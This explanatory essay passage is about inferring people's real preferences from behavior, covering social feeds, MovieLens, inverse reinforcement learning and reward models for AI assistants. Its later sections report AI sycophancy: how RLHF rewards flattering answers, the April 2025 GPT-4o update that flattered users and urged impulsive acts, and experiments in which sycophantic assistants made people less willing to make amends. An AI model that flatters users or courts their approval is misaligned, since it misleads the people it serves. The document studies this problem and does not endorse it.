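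Meta counts the rise in engagement as a success, but engagement can rise while users get less from a platform, as the chips-and-salad model showed. The choice of survey question also matters. Doritos match their owner's interests very well, so a survey about interests would not have detected the mistake in the pantry example. *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compares three questions. It favors one that asks how likely the viewer is to return for more posts like this, because the answers best predicted who came back the next day. Choosing a question by how well it predicts behavior largely defeats the purpose of asking, since someone who expects to be drawn back against their better judgment should also answer "very likely".

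Answers to the new question correlated only 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, and 0.58 with answers about interests. Questions about stated preference therefore measure several different things, and platforms get different results from them. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several companies found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. The results depended on the wording and on how the companies defined retention.

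The method of asking also affects the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds built from interviews to a baseline feed 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. When people specified their preferences through a structured manual procedure, the split was 33% to 28%. People may answer a question shown between two videos as automatically as they click. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people get closer to a considered judgment.

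### Comparing behaviors, and the need for a model

A second method doesn't require asking people what they want, because some recorded actions are more deliberate than others. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about what they do on seven platforms and found that some behaviors were much more automatic than others, even within one platform. If a type of post gets many quick clicks but few people read it to the end or share it, the clicks probably overstate how much people want it. Engineers could learn which posts show this pattern and rank them lower.

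Giving more weight to the deliberate actions would reduce the bias but not remove it, since even those actions are partly automatic. To remove it, engineers have to extrapolate to behavior more deliberate than any they have recorded. Suppose they place actions on a scale from 0, fully deliberate, to 1, fully automatic. Clicks score 0.8 and show an own-group advantage of 6 points, while shares score 0.4 and show 4 points. If the relationship is a straight line, fully deliberate choices would show 2 points. If the line flattens below 0.4, the figure could be close to 4, and if it steepens, the advantage could disappear. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

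More data on clicks and shares would not reveal the shape of the curve, because none of it would fall below 0.4. The shape has to come from a psychological theory that predicts amounts. Kleinberg and colleagues complain that psychologists mostly predict only the direction of an effect, such as that people stereotype more when they act automatically. They suggest following the example of the economics of impatience. Psychologists had documented for decades that people prefer $5 today to $10 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if both dates were a week away. Once economists had written this as an equation, they could estimate its parameters and work out which taxes or savings plans would leave people better off.

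Ranking actions by how deliberate they are may also mislead engineers about what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that users of X, formerly Twitter, said they held with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. The evidence is thin, because replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but the result is plausible, because a person can take great care over a reply to a post they would rather not have seen. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that commenting may be one of the more deliberate actions. Even if it is, a platform that gave comments more weight could show people more of what angers them.

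Kleinberg and colleagues don't expect inversion to be perfect, and they cite search engines as proof that it needn't be. People click on results near the top of a page partly because they look there first and stop early. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking searchers' eyes, and engineers then corrected for it. Suppose that out of 100 searchers, 90 look at the first result and 18 click on it, while 30 look at the fifth and 12 click on it. The first gets more clicks, but only 20% of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 40% for the fifth, so the fifth should probably move up. Engineers did this without knowing much else about what searchers were thinking. Feed designers have a harder problem, because an eye tracker can record whether someone looked at a result, but no comparable instrument can record whether someone wanted a post.

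### Forecasting one's own ratings on MovieLens

All these methods assume that people can say something useful about what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested a version of that assumption on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where members rate films and receive recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, members were asked on the site's homepage how they expected to rate particular films they said they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues found 551 forecasts, by 277 members, where the member rated the film at least a day later.

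Members' forecasts correlated 0.69 with their later ratings. The site's own predictions correlated 0.34, and three recommenders that the researchers trained reached 0.54 to 0.59, even though they were trained on about 33 million ratings, including each member's most recent ones. When Chen and colleagues added the member's forecast to all the information the machines had, the squared error of the prediction fell by 26%. In earlier comparisons, machines had predicted better than people. In one, by a group that included Mullainathan and Kleinberg, a recommender predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than the person's friends and family did. But unlike the MovieLens members, the friends and family were predicting someone else's taste.

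Machines predicted ratings about as well as people did when the machines had plenty of data. Some members forecast their ratings for films they had rated years before and apparently forgotten. These were mostly older, popular films, and these members had typically rated almost 2,000 others. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the machines' predictions. The trained recommenders were also about as good as members at predicting which of two films the member would later rank higher. The recommenders were right 64% to 67% of the time and members 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

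Getting answers took many prompts, since members left 98.8% of about three million unanswered. Reusing old answers would not have helped, because a member's earlier forecasts about other films added nothing detectable to the machines' predictions, while the forecast for the film in question added a great deal. This suggests a limit to correcting feeds with small surveys. A survey can show that a category of posts gets more clicks than people think it deserves, but it may miss what one person knows about one item.

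Members followed only 2.1% of all forecasts with a rating, and did so far more often for films they expected to love. The result held when Chen and colleagues reweighted the sample to allow for this selection. More important for inversion, the recommenders in the study learned from ratings, which are already stated opinions, so the comparison does not show how much asking adds to records of clicks or viewing time. The outcome was also a rating, which does not measure long-term welfare, since someone can correctly forecast that they will give a film five stars and still regret staying up to watch it.

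## Learning a reward from human choices: recommenders and AI assistants

MovieLens can ask its members what they think of a film, but engineers who have only records of what people did can try to infer their goals through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, which is a score for outcomes, and a program learns which actions earn the most reward. In the inverse version, the program observes a person's actions and infers the reward the person is pursuing. It can then pursue the same goal in new situations, perhaps better than the person did.

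### The same actions, opposite goals

Most of these methods assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some such assumption, observing a person's actions cannot rule out any reward. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. The planner corresponds to *f* in the formula *b* = *f*(*m*, *c*) above. For any actions and any reward, some planner turns that reward into those actions. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces those actions whatever the reward is.

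The owner of the smart pantry finishes every open bag of Doritos. They may want Doritos and be good at getting them, want to avoid Doritos but reliably do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing in particular and finish bags out of habit. All three explanations predict the same empty bags. In general, if a planner *p* and a reward *R* fit someone's behavior, so do −*p* and −*R*, where −*p* is a planner that acts on the reverse of any reward it receives, so the two minus signs cancel. Watching the owner in more kitchens doesn't help, since the reversed explanation makes the same predictions there.

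Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and argue that preferring simplicity favors the wrong accounts. The reversed account is only slightly longer than the original. A realistic account of human biases is long, while one of the shortest accounts is that people get a reward for doing whatever they actually do. This is the purest form of revealed preference, under which people never make mistakes. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

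Because people share assumptions about how minds work, they don't conclude that the pantry's owner hates Doritos and eats them out of perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that programs need similar assumptions, which they call normative because observation alone can't supply them. The psychological models that Kleinberg and colleagues ask for would have to include some of these assumptions, such as the premise that people's judgments count for more when they are rested than when they are tired.

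In practice, the harder choice is between planners that are all plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner finishes the bag on 90 evenings out of 100. A common method assumes that the chance of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its value. Eating is nine times as likely as stopping, so the method infers that the owner values eating 2.2 units more than stopping. But if an open bag adds 3 units of impulse, the owner actually prefers stopping, by 0.8. An engineer who allowed for only 1 unit of impulse would conclude that the owner prefers eating, by 1.2. All three models predict exactly 90 evenings of eating. Overestimating the impulse is also harmful, because the pantry would withhold food from someone who enjoys it.

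### A recommender that infers "mental reward"

*MTRec* (2025), by researchers at three universities and the technology company Huawei, applies inverse reinforcement learning to recommendations. It starts from a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues would recognize, in which someone clicks on an attractive headline and dislikes the article. The researchers call the private feeling after each action its mental reward. They assume that this feeling affects what users do next, and that users act so as to maximize the total over time. The method has three steps:

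1. Engineers record what each user saw and whether the response was positive, such as a click, or negative, such as a skip.
2. An algorithm finds the mental rewards that best explain those responses as the choices of someone maximizing them. It estimates a range of rewards for each action, because the same item may please someone on one day and not on another.
3. Engineers add the estimated rewards to the training of an ordinary recommender, which otherwise learns only to predict responses.

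The method can detect some disappointments. If people click on a certain kind of headline and then avoid similar ones, a low reward would explain the change. But it can't detect disappointment when people keep coming back, as they do with a bag of Doritos. A viewer who keeps watching on impulse behaves just as the method expects a satisfied viewer to behave. Assuming that users maximize their mental reward therefore amounts to revealed preference, applied to a sequence of choices instead of a single click.

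The researchers tested *MTRec* on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Over seven days, average viewing time was about 7% higher than with a recommender trained on clicks alone. They take this as proof of better recommendations, but viewing time also rises when videos are harder to stop watching. Some of the gain may come from better recommendations, because a recommender trained on clicks tends to favor videos that people open and quickly abandon, and replacing those would lengthen viewing. A satisfaction survey like Meta's could have helped distinguish the two explanations. The test also gave dissatisfied users only a week to quit.

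The researchers call it "almost impossible" to evaluate the mental rewards directly, since nobody knows the true values. As indirect support, they report that a noticeable share of users' actions had low estimated rewards, which they interpret as a mismatch between what users did and what they wanted. A low estimate could equally mean that the model explains that action badly.

Researchers can at least compare such inferences with what people say about themselves. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, had a language model infer Amazon shoppers' beliefs from what they chose and what else was on the page. They too assumed that shoppers act rationally on their beliefs, but they checked the resulting profiles against surveys, personality tests and interviews. The profiles predicted things like attitudes to shopping at least as well as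 interview-based profiles did.

### Inferring motives from a computer screen

*Behavior Latticing*, a paper from Stanford University, cites "The Inversion Problem" as its reason for looking beyond what users do. It gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that learned only from her behavior would offer to do more homework.

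Their system takes screenshots as a person works, and a language model turns these into factual observations. A second model groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can belong to several groups. The system then groups the motives from different days in the same way to find those that recur. One participant checked Instagram likes, programming-contest rankings and his peers' salaries. The system connected these habits and inferred that he often judged himself by external measures. He knew about all three habits but had not linked them.

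Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then rated statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and preferences. They gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's, but scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. The authors say that accuracy did not suffer, because the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but nine people are too few to rule out a real loss. People may also agree with a statement because it would fit almost anyone. Showing participants some statements written about somebody else would test for that.

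Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are better evidence of inversion than *MTRec*'s viewing time, because the researchers asked people whether the actions addressed their needs.

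The psychological model is hard to inspect, however, because it is whatever the language model has learned about human motives. Ludwig and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can seem to understand behavioral economics and psychology without doing so. Some of the system's errors were moral judgments. It treated one participant's evenings of cooking with friends as a problem for his research, and he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. Another participant found several statements skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. The authors also warn that others could use such inferences for surveillance or persuasion.

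### Assistants trained on comparisons

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explicitly extended Kleinberg and colleagues' argument to the training of AI assistants. Developers train assistants partly on the choices of raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to these choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the choice depend only on the difference *d* between the rewards of answers A and B:

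probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*))

If two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time, and if one is ahead by 1 unit, they choose it 73% of the time. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw, and the other praises the plan. On reflection, raters would value the praise 1 unit less than the criticism, but flattery adds 2 units to its appeal when they choose. The praise comes out 1 unit ahead, so they choose it 73% of the time. From 100 ratings, engineers would typically estimate its lead at between 0.6 and 1.4, and from 10,000 ratings at between 0.96 and 1.04. The extra ratings make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong, because on reflection raters would put the praise 1 unit behind.

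Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief. If raters' choices fit the formula, even with unlimited data, the reward model scores sycophantic answers higher on average exactly when the raters prefer them on average. This average reflects how strongly raters feel, so an intense dislike of a few sycophantic answers can outweigh a mild liking for many.

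Training can then make the assistant more sycophantic than the raters' choices suggest. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version of training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the assistant originally praised and criticized the business plan equally often. The table shows how often it would praise the plan after training.

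| Strength of training (*β*) | No correction | Penalty of 1 for praise | Penalty of 2 for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is 1 in this example. Engineers would have to subtract the full 2 to recover the raters' considered judgment. They could estimate that number with an experiment that varied only the flattery. They would still have to decide whether to subtract all of it, because some people want encouragement even on reflection.

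Real reward models are less biased than the one in the example. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, so the same method of training can also make an assistant more truthful.

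Two answers can differ in many ways besides flattery, and a single choice does not show which difference mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare this to a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes mattered and alphabetical order didn't, but the standard formula treats both as equally plausible reasons. Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condenses these into about ten factors, and limits the reward model to those factors. After each choice, it also shows people in plain words what it has inferred so they can correct it.

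In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and films (449), restricting the model in this way improved its predictions of further choices, and participants' corrections could improve them again. Better predictions of choices are not evidence of successful inversion, but participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their preferences. If raters noticed that they favoured answers that agreed with them, and disowned that bias, they could use such a system to remove it from their inferred preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test this, but they did apply the first stage of their method to assistants' answers. The factors captured only 6% of the variation between those answers, compared with 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines.

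### The GPT-4o update and experiments on flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

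OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. In effect, it had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used more of their approval to check the result. But OpenAI called its assessment early and did not measure how much the thumbs data contributed on its own, so the episode illustrates the inversion problem without proving that it was the main cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if it can measure satisfaction by something other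 than whether people return.

Experiments show why users' approval can mislead. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. They set up one version of the model to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often. People who talked to the first, sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts in which most human readers had blamed the user, and the effects on their judgments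 were larger. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to make amends. It is less certain whether the ratings also misrepresent what people want. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved the support. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation. Researchers could test whether people stand by their ratings by telling them how the model had been set up and asking them to rate it again.

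### Helping people reach a considered choice

Ludwig and colleagues suggest that an algorithm does not need to infer a considered preference if it can help the person form one. The goal is "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls for the choice someone would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They describe a mistake as the difference between this choice and the actual one. Revealed preference assumes that the difference is zero. A nudge, such as enrolling all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. Recommenders usually assume that errors are random and cancel out. An algorithm acting as a thought partner would make none of these assumptions. It would explain the options, supply forecasts and point out common errors of reasoning.

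Their best example predates modern AI. In a savings program called Save More Tomorrow, a company offered its employees a meeting with a financial consultant, and 286 of the 315 it approached were interested. Of those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to wait until their next pay raise and 16% chose not to raise them. An automatic increase would have treated all of them alike. The evidence for algorithms is weaker. Ludwig and colleagues had language models rewrite a confusing court summons and two credit card offers. The new versions are easier to read, but Ludwig and colleagues did not test whether they helped anyone make better decisions. In a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, training that included a computer simulator cut non-lethal use of force by 23%. That reduction is important for the public, but it doesn't show that the officers'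 choices came closer to their own considered preferences.

Ludwig and colleagues propose testing whether a choice is a considered one by giving a small random sample of people further suggestions and describing the decision to them in other ways. Someone at reflective equilibrium should be less likely to change their mind. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect, and the experiments on flattery suggest a serious weakness. A sycophantic assistant left people more convinced that they were right, and conviction can also make a choice stable, so a helper that talked people into a preference could pass the test. The danger is greatest when people have no settled preference beforehand, which Infante and colleagues think is common, because there is then no earlier preference to check the result against.

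Researchers could reduce this risk by having people discuss the same decision with several assistants, each inclined toward a different option, and checking whether people's choices change with the assistant. If they do, at least some of the preference came from the assistant. Consistent choices would be more reassuring, but the comparison would miss any bias the assistants shared because they had learned from the same kind of ratings.
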